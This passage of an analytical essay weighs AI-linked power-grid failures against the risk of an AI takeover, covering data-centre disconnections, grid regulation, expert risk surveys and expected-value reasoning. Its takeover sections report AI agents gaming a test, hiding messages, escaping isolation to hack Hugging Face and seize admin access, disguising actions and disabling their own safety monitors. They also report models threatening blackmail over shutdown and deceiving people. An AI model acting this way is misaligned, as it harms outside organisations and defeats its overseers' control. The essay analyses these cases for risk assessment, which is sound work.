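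NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists "significant oscillations that occur in seconds" and the sudden disconnections among the reasons for its alert that May. The alert doesn't give the size of any swing or link one to a blackout. The physics is clear enough, but the alert is weak evidence about how close these swings have come to causing damage. Data centres can smooth them by using batteries, limiting how fast the chips' power use changes, or giving waiting chips pointless calculations to do, though the last wastes electricity.

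### From warnings to rules

NERC's reliability standards didn't cover data centres, so it began by warning the utilities and grid operators that serve them. It issued the first alert on 9 September 2025, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026). This was a Level 2 alert, which makes recommendations, and it followed several events in which large customers had unexpectedly cut their demand by 1,000 megawatts or more. Utility Dive reports that NERC concluded from the replies that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for dealing with data centres.

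On 4 May 2026 NERC moved to its highest level of alert with NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It asked utilities and grid operators to take seven actions:

1. Collect data on how each site's equipment responds to disturbances, and use it in computer models of the grid.
2. Study how much demand an area could lose at once and what would follow.
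3. Study the grid again when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use, such as from data storage to AI training.
4. Test sites before they go into service, if possible with the voltage 10 percent above and below normal.
5. Work out how each site's protection settings respond to ordinary faults, and help owners improve them where possible.
6. Install devices that record what a site does during a disturbance.
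7. Set up direct communication between control rooms and data centres.

The companies had to reply by 3 August, but NERC couldn't penalise them for not carrying out the actions. The Virginia event happened twelve days before that deadline.

Regulators were already preparing binding rules. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, had ordered six grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers. According to Egan and Choi (2026), two PJM engineers, FERC also asked PJM whether data centres needed requirements for ride-through, which means staying connected during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance. On 16 July, FERC gave NERC until 31 December to submit its first mandatory standards for data centres (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). Texas, which runs its own grid, had approved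 a ride-through rule a week earlier, and it took effect on 1 August.

In August, NERC (2026) opened for comment draft standards that covered the data sites must provide, their communication with operators, and the coordination of their protection systems. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards passed a final industry ballot in October. They would apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. A spring draft had set the limits at 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts, so many smaller sites are no longer covered. That could matter because a group of 40-megawatt sites with the same settings would disconnect together, just as a few large ones would.

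Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November. NERC's first standards were not due to include a minimum level of ride-through, which PJM expects NERC to add in 2027. PJM's own proposal, filed on 16 November, is meant to keep data centres connected during disturbances like the one in July.

Applying such rules to existing sites is harder. A September draft of PJM's *Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) required an existing site to comply if changes to it after 1 November brought its demand to 50 megawatts or more. Projects that had already reached certain stages by that date came under separate transitional terms. The sites that disconnected in July all existed already, so a rule that mainly covers new construction would do little at first to prevent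 another such event.

### Who should pay for ride-through

Grid operators think the data centres disconnect too readily. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said after the July event that they are "too sensitive to the kind of voltage that they like" and should stay connected through a fault that the grid clears normally. He compared them to wind and solar plants, which used to disconnect during minor disturbances for similar reasons.

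Savalia largely agrees, and he tells his own industry to stop using dip counters that keep a site off the grid for hours. But he says that not every site can easily ride through a disturbance. Some need only different settings, others need new software from the UPS manufacturer or a redesign that takes years, and some existing equipment can't do it at all. Riding through also lets a disturbance reach further into the building, which puts more of the risk on the owner's computers.

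He also complains that data centres can't coordinate their settings with a line's reconnection attempts if the utility doesn't publish when those attempts happen. He considers some planning assumptions too harsh as well. In Texas, if planners don't know a site's settings, the grid operator's guidance is to assume that the site will disconnect when the voltage stays below 75 percent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and not reconnect. Every dip in the 2024 Virginia incident was deeper and longer than that, yet most of the demand that was eventually lost stayed connected until the third dip.

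Savalia doesn't ask other electricity customers to pay for ride-through. He wants grid operators to pay data centres that reduce their demand on request, but argues that nobody will trust that service from an industry that sometimes drops gigawatts without warning. In a separate dispute with PJM, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, fears that PJM's plan to study new power stations and new data centres together will cause delays, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. PJM says the plan would let states and utilities bill data-centre companies directly for the grid upgrades their data centres require.

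There is a good case for making data centre owners pay for equipment inside their buildings, since they chose it and they benefit from computers that never stop. But the cheapest remedy may sometimes be on the utility's side. In 2024, if each attempt to reconnect the line had come just over a minute after the previous one, no site would have counted three dips within a minute. The line would have been out of service for a few more minutes whenever a fault took more than one attempt to clear. Changing the sites' counters instead would avoid that delay. Neither change requires much new equipment, so utilities and data centres could start before they settle who pays for the expensive work.

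### What kind of AI risk this is

Under the four-way test, AI's part in these disconnections is the electricity it uses. The UPSs and dip counters follow fixed rules, and nobody has blamed a decision by an AI system. If the data centres in northern Virginia ran payroll software that used the same amount of power instead of AI models, they would still disconnect at the same voltage. Cryptocurrency mines, which needn't run any AI, have disconnected in the same way.

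The available figures don't show how much of the lost demand came from AI. But AI is a major reason the industry is growing so fast, so it is fair to say AI is making this problem worse, though nobody can say by how much.

That supports the first premise of the priority argument better than the blackouts in Ohio and Spain did. But it doesn't make a strong case for AI research, because power engineers can fix most of the problem with better settings and coordination. The training swings are a partial exception, because the people who write training software can reduce them.

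The harm has been small so far because operators brought the grid back under control each time. A major blackout caused by data centres disconnecting is still a prediction, but it is based on three measured events and well-understood physics.

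## Is the risk of an AI takeover too speculative to plan for?

The second premise of the priority argument is that an AI takeover is speculative. A takeover would require several things to go wrong in sequence, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

### The takeover argument in four links

The argument is a chain:

1. AI systems become capable enough to take control from people.
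2. Some of them pursue goals their makers did not intend.
3. People fail to notice in time, or notice and fail to stop them.
4. The loss of control is permanent.

The usual reason for expecting such capable systems is that AI could speed up its own development. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) explains that once a system is as good at AI research as the people who built it, it could design a better successor, which could do the same, until AI soon surpassed human ability. This is theoretical, and Brookings doubted it. It cited a survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time to prepare. Its assessment of the agents is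 now badly out of date. A year later, hundreds of agents at OpenAI were dividing up research projects and working on them for days, although they were researching how to cheat on a test.

The second link doesn't require malice, because developers train a system by rewarding results, and the reward never captures exactly what they want. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. In theory, some subgoals are also useful for almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a very capable AI whose only goal was to make paper clips. It would have a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, since it would make fewer paper clips if they did. Laboratory tests have produced milder versions of this behavior. In one that Brookings describes, Anthropic's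 models sometimes threatened to reveal a man's extramarital affair if he shut them down before they had finished their tasks. The situation was artificial, so the test shows that models can behave this way but doesn't measure how often they would.

A system that could plan would also do better to hide an unwanted goal until nobody could interfere. Laboratory tests show that models can deceive individual people. In one test, GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight to persuade a hired worker to get it past a website check that keeps programs out. Fooling one stranger is much easier than fooling a company that is watching for trouble, and the best evidence about fooling companies comes from 2026.

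The fourth link rests on theory alone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's argument that people consist of useful materials and need many more to survive, so a superintelligence that took these for its own purposes could quickly cause our extinction. People might also lose control gradually. No experiment can show that either kind of loss would be permanent, because if people regain control afterwards, the loss wasn't permanent.

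### The sceptics' best arguments

Some sceptics dispute the last link by asking what extinction would physically require. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that one species wipes out another by competing for the same resources, hunting it, or changing the environment it depends on. They argue that greater intelligence does not decide the outcome, since the spread of plants probably helped cause a mass extinction of animals, which are more intelligent than plants.

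They argue that none of these routes is open to AI at present. People supply AI systems with electricity, chips and buildings, and a superintelligence would presumably understand that it could not survive if it killed them. To manage without people, it would need mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the supply chains between them to run by themselves. Robots are improving much more slowly than software, so a fully automated economy is a long way off, and every major step towards it would give people a chance to intervene. An AI that controlled weapons of mass destruction could kill huge numbers of people, but governments would first have to build weapons that it could control.

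This argument is strong against sudden extinction but weaker against a takeover, because people can be ruled by someone who depends on them, as farmers are by dictators. An AI system that needed human labour might pay for it or trick people into providing it. Richards and colleagues consider the possibility of trickery and recommend teaching people to recognise AI manipulation, much as companies teach staff to recognise scam emails. That would help against today's systems, but it's hard to see why it would be enough against one that is far better than humans at persuasion.

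Their argument also depends on people recognising when to intervene. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving expects the opposite (Irving (2026), *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*).

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the earlier steps in the argument. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use a new technology well, and organisations adopt it especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In their view, a system that misunderstood its instructions as badly as the paper-clip maker would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very intelligent system can do only what its access allows, and people can restrict that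 access with ordinary controls such as monitoring, audits and limited permissions.

Markets and power grids fit this description fairly well. Trading firms still mostly use AI to supply a forecast to an ordinary program, and people still make the main switching decisions on high-voltage networks. But the argument depends on AI having only the access people choose to give it.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to focusing policy on artificial general intelligence. They take long-term risks seriously, but think much of the debate treats the arrival of superintelligence as a fact that policy must adapt to, when people could decide not to build it. Many who fear a takeover would agree that people have this choice, which is why some of them want to ban superintelligence.

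Loi and colleagues also object to the probabilities given for an AI catastrophe. These come from expert opinion, not from repeated trials like the probability of a coin landing heads, and putting both into the same formula makes the opinion look like a measurement. This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Loi and colleagues themselves describe another path to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracies and leave the world too divided to deal with existential threats. They consider this path about as plausible as AI misalignment, also without repeated trials to support that judgement.

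### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the break-in happened. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, and had relaxed their usual safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access, but they found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. Some went on to attack other companies' systems.

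They ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Then they turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI says its products and customers' data were not affected.

OpenAI also brought in outside investigators from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started used the main message board. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

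The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway, but their messages show that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the operation gained them nothing. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but joined in anyway.

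The investigators also found that agents had disguised some of their actions, on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated. Their report is limited because they spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week in July, and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not examine how the agents under investigation later gained control of the OpenAI cluster.

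People missed several chances to stop this. The agents' first message to each other dates from 12 May, and in late May an OpenAI team saw both the messaging and the forbidden internet access. On 5 July the security team dealt with an outage that the agents had caused. The team closed some of the gaps and unknowingly wiped the message board, but the leaders didn't realise that the board existed or what it meant. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. An alert on 19 July led investigators to the agents, eight days after the main attack began and three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

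### Other companies' incidents

Other companies soon reported break-ins too. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real organisations.
- Meta disclosed one such case in August.
- Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.
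- Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had got into a public health-statistics website in June. It reached no personal information.

These cases are less independent than they look, because the same testing company, Irregular, was running the tests at both Meta and Google. Irregular said that Meta's case involved a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Anthropic's total is one incident per 47,000 runs, but that doesn't measure how likely a model is to misbehave when it can. Its models were mistakenly connected to the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and a run in which a model had no way out of the test environment is no evidence of what it would have done with one.

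On 28 September OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said the model was much better at completing tasks, but that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. In October Anthropic disclosed that, during a test, its Mythos 5 model had invented identities to pressure a real software developer. Anthropic found it very difficult to stop the model, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people.

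Nobody has a reliable count of such incidents. METR has documented 44 in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group cited by Hindustan Times, counted about 11 loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases. The totals differ so much because people are counting different things, so a rising total may partly reflect companies looking harder for incidents.

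### How much the incidents prove

The reassuring interpretation is that these were security failures during unusual tests. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, reduced their safeguards, given many of them impossible tasks and failed to isolate them properly. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI claims that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the attack. People stopped the attack once they understood what was happening. On this view the incidents support Narayanan and Kapoor, since the obvious remedies are ordinary security measures such as better isolation and faster alarms.

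Much of this is true, but it leaves out how the agents came to behave this way. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded the problem was as much about alignment, meaning whether a system's goals match what its makers want, as about security. Cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model responsible, and the training rewarded it. The claim about guardrails is also OpenAI's own, and checking it was outside METR's remit. In October, two OpenAI agents switched off or weakened tools meant to detect misbehaviour, and the company told reporters it had no satisfying explanation (NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*).

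The takeover argument never depended on malice, so the lack of malice here does little to weaken it. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. The theory of useful subgoals predicts this behavior, and it happened in real companies' systems when the agents were only trying to score well on a test. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about access also looks weaker, since the agents obtained access that nobody had given them.

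But the incidents don't show agents trying to take power from humanity, or keeping control once people tried to remove them. The message board did return in July, but OpenAI hadn't known it was there, so its return hardly tests whether agents could survive a determined effort to shut them down.

Part of the disagreement is over the phrase "loss of control". A United Nations scientific panel uses it for any situation in which people can't reliably direct, limit or stop an autonomous AI system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that control has already been lost several times, and by the panel's definition he is right. A takeover, however, requires a permanent loss. In September the researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s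 human extinction warning*.

| Link | Theory | Laboratory tests | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable enough to take control | Yes | Long, complex projects, but nothing close to a takeover | Break-ins at several organisations |
| Unintended goals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People fail to notice or stop it | Yes | Models can deceive individuals | Unnoticed or misunderstood for weeks, then stopped |
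| Permanent loss of control | Yes | None | None |

### What experts estimate

The best-known probabilities come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the results for 2023. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the next round, held in December 2024 but published only in September 2026. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom*, reports how widely the answers varied.

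The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The definition includes a disaster from which humanity recovers, but not a bloodless takeover.

| Survey | Event | Median | Spread or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 (1,321 answers) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | Mean 16.2%; middle 90 percent of answers from 0% to 70% |
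| AI Impacts, December 2024 (1,580 people in the analysis) | The same | 10% | Mean 18.3%; middle half of answers from 1% to 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, May–June 2026 | More than a tenth of humanity dies, by 2100 | 2% | If AI progress is slow |
| The same experts | The same | 10% | If AI progress is rapid |

The median in the AI Impacts survey rose from 5% to 10% within about a year, but the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change of opinion could easily have moved the median that far. The answers also predate the incidents of 2026.

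Several other surveys sound similar but measure something else. In an Institute for Security and Technology survey about national security, 33 percent of respondents expected AI to escape human control for good within ten years. That figure is the share of people who expect it, not the probability that it will happen. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years if nobody acts, but its definition of catastrophe includes financial losses above $100 billion, which needn't involve any deaths. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey wanted to slow or stop the most advanced AI development, but a researcher could want that whether they put the risk at 2 percent or 50 percent.

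### Why the estimates deserve little trust

Only 10 percent of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded. Those who worry about AI may have been keener to answer, although researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined an earlier invitation because he thought many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear doom, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Nearly all the participants answered the extinction questions, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains in reply to a complaint that only a handful did, but we can't infer from this what the people who ignored the invitation think.

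Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when organisers put a similar question to the audience of a Harvard event about AI existential risk, the median answer fell between 40 and 60 percent. That figure should not be read as an estimate of the risk, because the respondents had chosen to attend an event on the subject.

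Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, researchers put a 50 percent chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The questions differ, but not by enough to justify a 56-year gap. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), mentions a more extreme case from 2023, in which rewording a question about existential risk changed the estimate by a factor of 750,000.

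Individual experts are no more consistent with each other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy). Irving says about 50 percent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 50 percent, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives it as 10 to 20 percent. In 2026 Hinton called 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026)).

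The chain helps to explain why informed people end up so far apart. To get a probability for the whole argument, one multiplies the probability of each link, assuming that the earlier links have already happened:

P(takeover) = P(capable) × P(unintended goals) × P(not stopped) × P(permanent)

If one person gives the four links probabilities of 80, 50, 30 and 30 percent, multiplying them gives 3.6 percent. Another person who gives them 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent gets about 30 percent. Their estimates for any one link differ by at most 40 percentage points, but their results differ by a factor of about eight. The last link has the least evidence and affects the result as much as any other.

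Agreement around 10 percent wouldn't be strong evidence either, since people who give estimates have often read other people's. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of exactly 10 percent, with far less variation than among researchers. He thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, so their answers add almost no evidence.

The surveys show that many AI researchers take the danger seriously. About half of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave the worst outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. But the evidence doesn't justify treating that 10 percent like a machine's known failure rate.

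Experts are much more confident about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected the causes to be cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

### What "speculative" fairly covers

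People who call an AI takeover speculative may mean that nobody knows how likely it is, that it has never happened, or that there is no evidence for it. There can be evidence for a risk even if the first two are true. The Iberian blackout was the first of its kind, but engineers already understood why lightly loaded lines have high voltages and why generators disconnect.

An AI takeover is uncertain and unprecedented, but some steps in the argument for it have evidence behind them. "Speculative" is a fair word for the claim that AI systems could keep control permanently despite everything people and governments would do to regain it, because only theory supports that claim. It is also fair for any precise probability of doom. It no longer fits the claims that AI agents pursue goals their makers didn't intend and that a leading company can overlook this for weeks, because both have happened.

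Much of the planning concerns those two claims. A company can isolate its tests properly, restrict what agents can access and practise shutting them down without deciding whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 30 percent. Even someone who completely rejects the fourth link has good reasons to want these precautions.

People who want to put present-day risks first can't dismiss all work on takeover as speculative. There is now evidence from real companies' servers that AI agents act against their makers' intentions, while the claim that AI makes market crashes worse lacks comparable real-world evidence.

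## Weighing frequent, proven harm against an uncertain catastrophe

The third premise of the priority argument is that proven harm should come before speculative harm. This is a rule for setting priorities, so evidence alone can't show that it's right. Evidence can show how large the proven harm is, though for blackouts and flash crashes this is harder to measure than one might expect.

### How many people a blackout kills

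Official counts of blackout deaths mostly cover accidents traceable to the outage. Spain and Portugal confirmed eight deaths from the blackout of April 2025, four of them from fumes or fires caused by makeshift heating, lighting or power. Other deaths, such as a heart attack on a dark staircase, look like ordinary ones. To include them, epidemiologists calculate excess deaths, which are the number of people who died minus an estimate of how many would have died without the blackout.

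Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights out*, applied this method to New York City during the blackout of August 2003. Accidental deaths more than doubled and deaths from disease rose by 25 percent, which they estimate amounted to about 90 excess deaths. People aged 65 to 74 were the most vulnerable. Suggested reasons include stopped lifts, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies (*Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*). New York had only about a sixth of the 50 million people affected, so the total for the whole blackout was probably higher. But multiplying 90 by six could overstate it, because few other places depend so much on lifts.

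Two studies estimate excess deaths from the Iberian blackout. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses Spain's daily mortality monitoring system. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) uses a more elaborate model that also covers Portugal. A negative number in the table means fewer deaths than expected.

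| Place and period | Excess deaths | 95 percent range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 28–30 April | 147 | −35 to 330 | García-García and colleagues |
| Spain, 28–30 April | 167 | 28 to 300 | Konstantinoudis and Riou |
| Spain, 28 April–4 May | 72 | −202 to 319 | Konstantinoudis and Riou |
| Portugal, 28–30 April | 6 | −65 to 73 | Konstantinoudis and Riou |

The two Spanish figures are close, but this is weak confirmation because both teams counted largely the same deaths. One team found the clearest increase among people aged 65 to 84, but the other found it among women aged 85 and over. García-García and colleagues point out that the excess they found ranked only twelfth among 162 three-day periods from the same weeks of six years, so it could have been due to chance.

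Over the whole week, the excess in Spain is no longer clear. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, though the extra days also add noise. Losing a few days of life is a much smaller harm than losing ten years. In New York, mortality stayed slightly high for the rest of August, so the blackout had not simply brought deaths forward by a few days.

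Results from other places vary too. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* reports that residents of Florida nursing homes that lost power had about a quarter higher odds of dying within a week of Hurricane Irma than residents of homes that kept it. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found little effect on deaths in the Tokyo area. Overall, the evidence suggests that a large blackout in a rich country can kill from a handful to a few hundred people, most of them old or ill.

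Estimates of the economic cost are even rougher. The official investigation of the 2003 blackout cited figures of $4 billion to $10 billion for the United States. Spain's main employers' federation put the cost of the 2025 blackout at about €1.6 billion. Another method is to multiply the total hours customers spent without power by an average hourly cost per customer. US utility data suggest around $300, averaged over homes and businesses. If the 2003 blackout cut off 20 million customers for ten hours each, the total comes to $60 billion, nearly four times the top of the official range after adjusting for inflation. The hourly figure may not suit such a long outage, or the official range may leave a lot out.

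### Who loses when a flash crash reverses

The crash of May 2010 briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value, but investors who didn't trade that afternoon had almost all their money back within half an hour.

The losers were people who sold near the bottom. Suppose a stop-loss order sold 100 shares at $20 each when they were worth $40 both before and after the crash. The seller would have lost $2,000 to the buyer, and the exchanges would have let the trade stand. Many such sellers were small investors, though the largest known loser was probably the mutual-fund group whose program helped start the crash.

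So most of the damage was a transfer between investors, which can be unfair without making society as a whole much poorer. Flash crashes also take up staff time in sorting out trades and lead some savers to decide that the stock market isn't safe for them. These costs are hard to measure, but they are probably much smaller than the cost of a large blackout, and a flash crash doesn't directly kill anyone. The serious danger is a crash that doesn't reverse and brings down banks or funds, which no flash crash has done so far.

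### Why the average blackout is misleading

Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) analysed 22 years of records in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*. The western North American grid had 111 blackouts that each cut off at least 100 megawatts, about five a year. The largest cut off 30,390 megawatts, about 300 times as much as the smallest.

Human height doesn't vary like this, because nobody is ten times as tall as anybody else's uncle. Blackout sizes have what statisticians call a heavy tail, in which very large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would allow. Above some minimum size, they roughly follow a power law:

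P(size > x) = (x / minimum size)^(−α)

The exponent α (alpha) measures how quickly blackouts become rarer as they get larger. With α = 1, blackouts ten times as large are ten times as rare, so the large ones cut off as much power in total as the far more common small ones. Carreras and colleagues found values close to 1.

Large blackouts also last longer, so their cost grows faster than their size. Carreras and colleagues made a rough allowance for the longer duration and estimated that blackouts above 1,000 megawatts account for nearly twelve times as much expected cost as those between 100 and 1,000. If cost were only proportional to size, the ratio would still be almost three.

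When a few rare events cause most of the total harm, a typical stretch of years makes the risk look smaller than it is. The average western blackout in this analysis was about 1,500 megawatts, but in two years out of three, the year's average would be below 1,000. Even a ten-year average would be within 500 megawatts of the overall average only about half the time. The 1,500 figure may also be too low, because the method gave almost no weight to blackouts larger than any in the records.

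Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, found the same problem on the local networks of five US utilities. For four of them, α was at or below 1, which means the power law implies an infinite average cost. No real blackout can cost an infinite amount, so they capped the worst case at a month without power for everyone. They also proposed another measure, the average of the costs' logarithms. Even with the cap, those four utilities would need at least a hundred times as many recorded events to estimate the average cost as accurately as the average logarithm.

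Averaging the logarithms of costs keeps one enormous event from dominating the result. Costs of $1, $100 and $10,000 have an ordinary average of $3,367, but on a logarithmic scale the average corresponds to $100. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) recommends the same approach for minutes without power. This is a good way for a utility to track whether its grid is improving. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend, because society has to pay the full $10,000.

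Researchers disagree about why blackout sizes have a heavy tail. One theory is that grids drift towards a critical state, in which a small fault can grow to any size. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) proposes instead that blackout sizes follow city sizes, which also have a heavy tail, and concludes that the average blackout size is finite. Whatever the explanation, choosing a remedy is difficult because, as Carreras and colleagues warn, some measures that prevent small blackouts can eventually make large ones more likely.

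The harm from blackouts is only partly proven. Blackouts have happened, but much of the expected harm comes from ones larger than any on record, so estimating it means extrapolating from smaller outages. There is data on thousands of those, which is still a much better basis for an estimate than anyone has for an AI takeover.

### Comparing a grid project with a takeover project

The usual way to compare a likely small harm with an unlikely large one is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

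Suppose that a certain sum, spent on grid safety, would save 50 lives. The same sum could go to research on preventing an AI takeover that would kill all 8 billion people. The research would save as many lives in expectation if it cut the probability of that event by

50 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000000625

or 6.25 in a billion. If the total risk were 5 percent, the research would have to remove only one eight-millionth of it. Put like this, the takeover project seems almost certain to win.

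The trouble is that nobody can measure what the project does to the probability.

| Change in the chance of the event | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Falls by 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Falls by 6.25 in a billion | 50 |
| Falls by 1 in a trillion | 0.008 |
| Rises by 1 in a million | −8,000 |

There is only one world, so no experiment could distinguish a risk of 5 percent from one of 4.9999 percent. The project could also backfire. A technique that makes AI systems easier to control may persuade companies to give them more power, and a safety test can itself go wrong, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how dangerous they were. Suppose a project has a 51 percent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. It would save 160 lives in expectation, but if the two chances were swapped, it would lead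 to 160 more deaths. Hardly anyone could justify an estimate of these chances to within two percentage points.

The 50 lives are uncertain too, as the Spanish estimates show. But grid engineers can install automatic controls in one region and see whether the voltage stays within limits. AI researchers can test whether a monitoring system catches misbehaving agents too, but they can't convert that result into a change in the risk of a takeover, so the final step of the calculation is always somebody's judgement. Expected value is still useful for showing how large an effect someone would have to believe in.

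### Whether tiny probabilities should count

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it ranks even a tiny chance of a benefit above a certain, modest one, provided the uncertain benefit is large enough. Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a mugger who has no weapon but promises an enormous reward to anyone who hands over his wallet. If the victim thinks there is any chance the promise is honest, the mugger can keep raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

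One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The best objection to this is an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. It starts with a certainty of saving ten lives, which can be swapped for a 99 percent chance of saving a thousand. Nearly everyone accepts. Each further swap multiplies the number of lives by 100 and the chance of success by 0.99. After 1,000 swaps the chance of success is about 1 in 23,000, and after 2,000 it is about 1 in 540 million. Anyone who doesn't want to end up there has to refuse one of the swaps, which means turning down a hundredfold gain because of a very slight drop in probability.

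Defenders of a threshold can reply that an arbitrary stopping point is less absurd than paying the mugger. I don't think either side has a comfortable answer.

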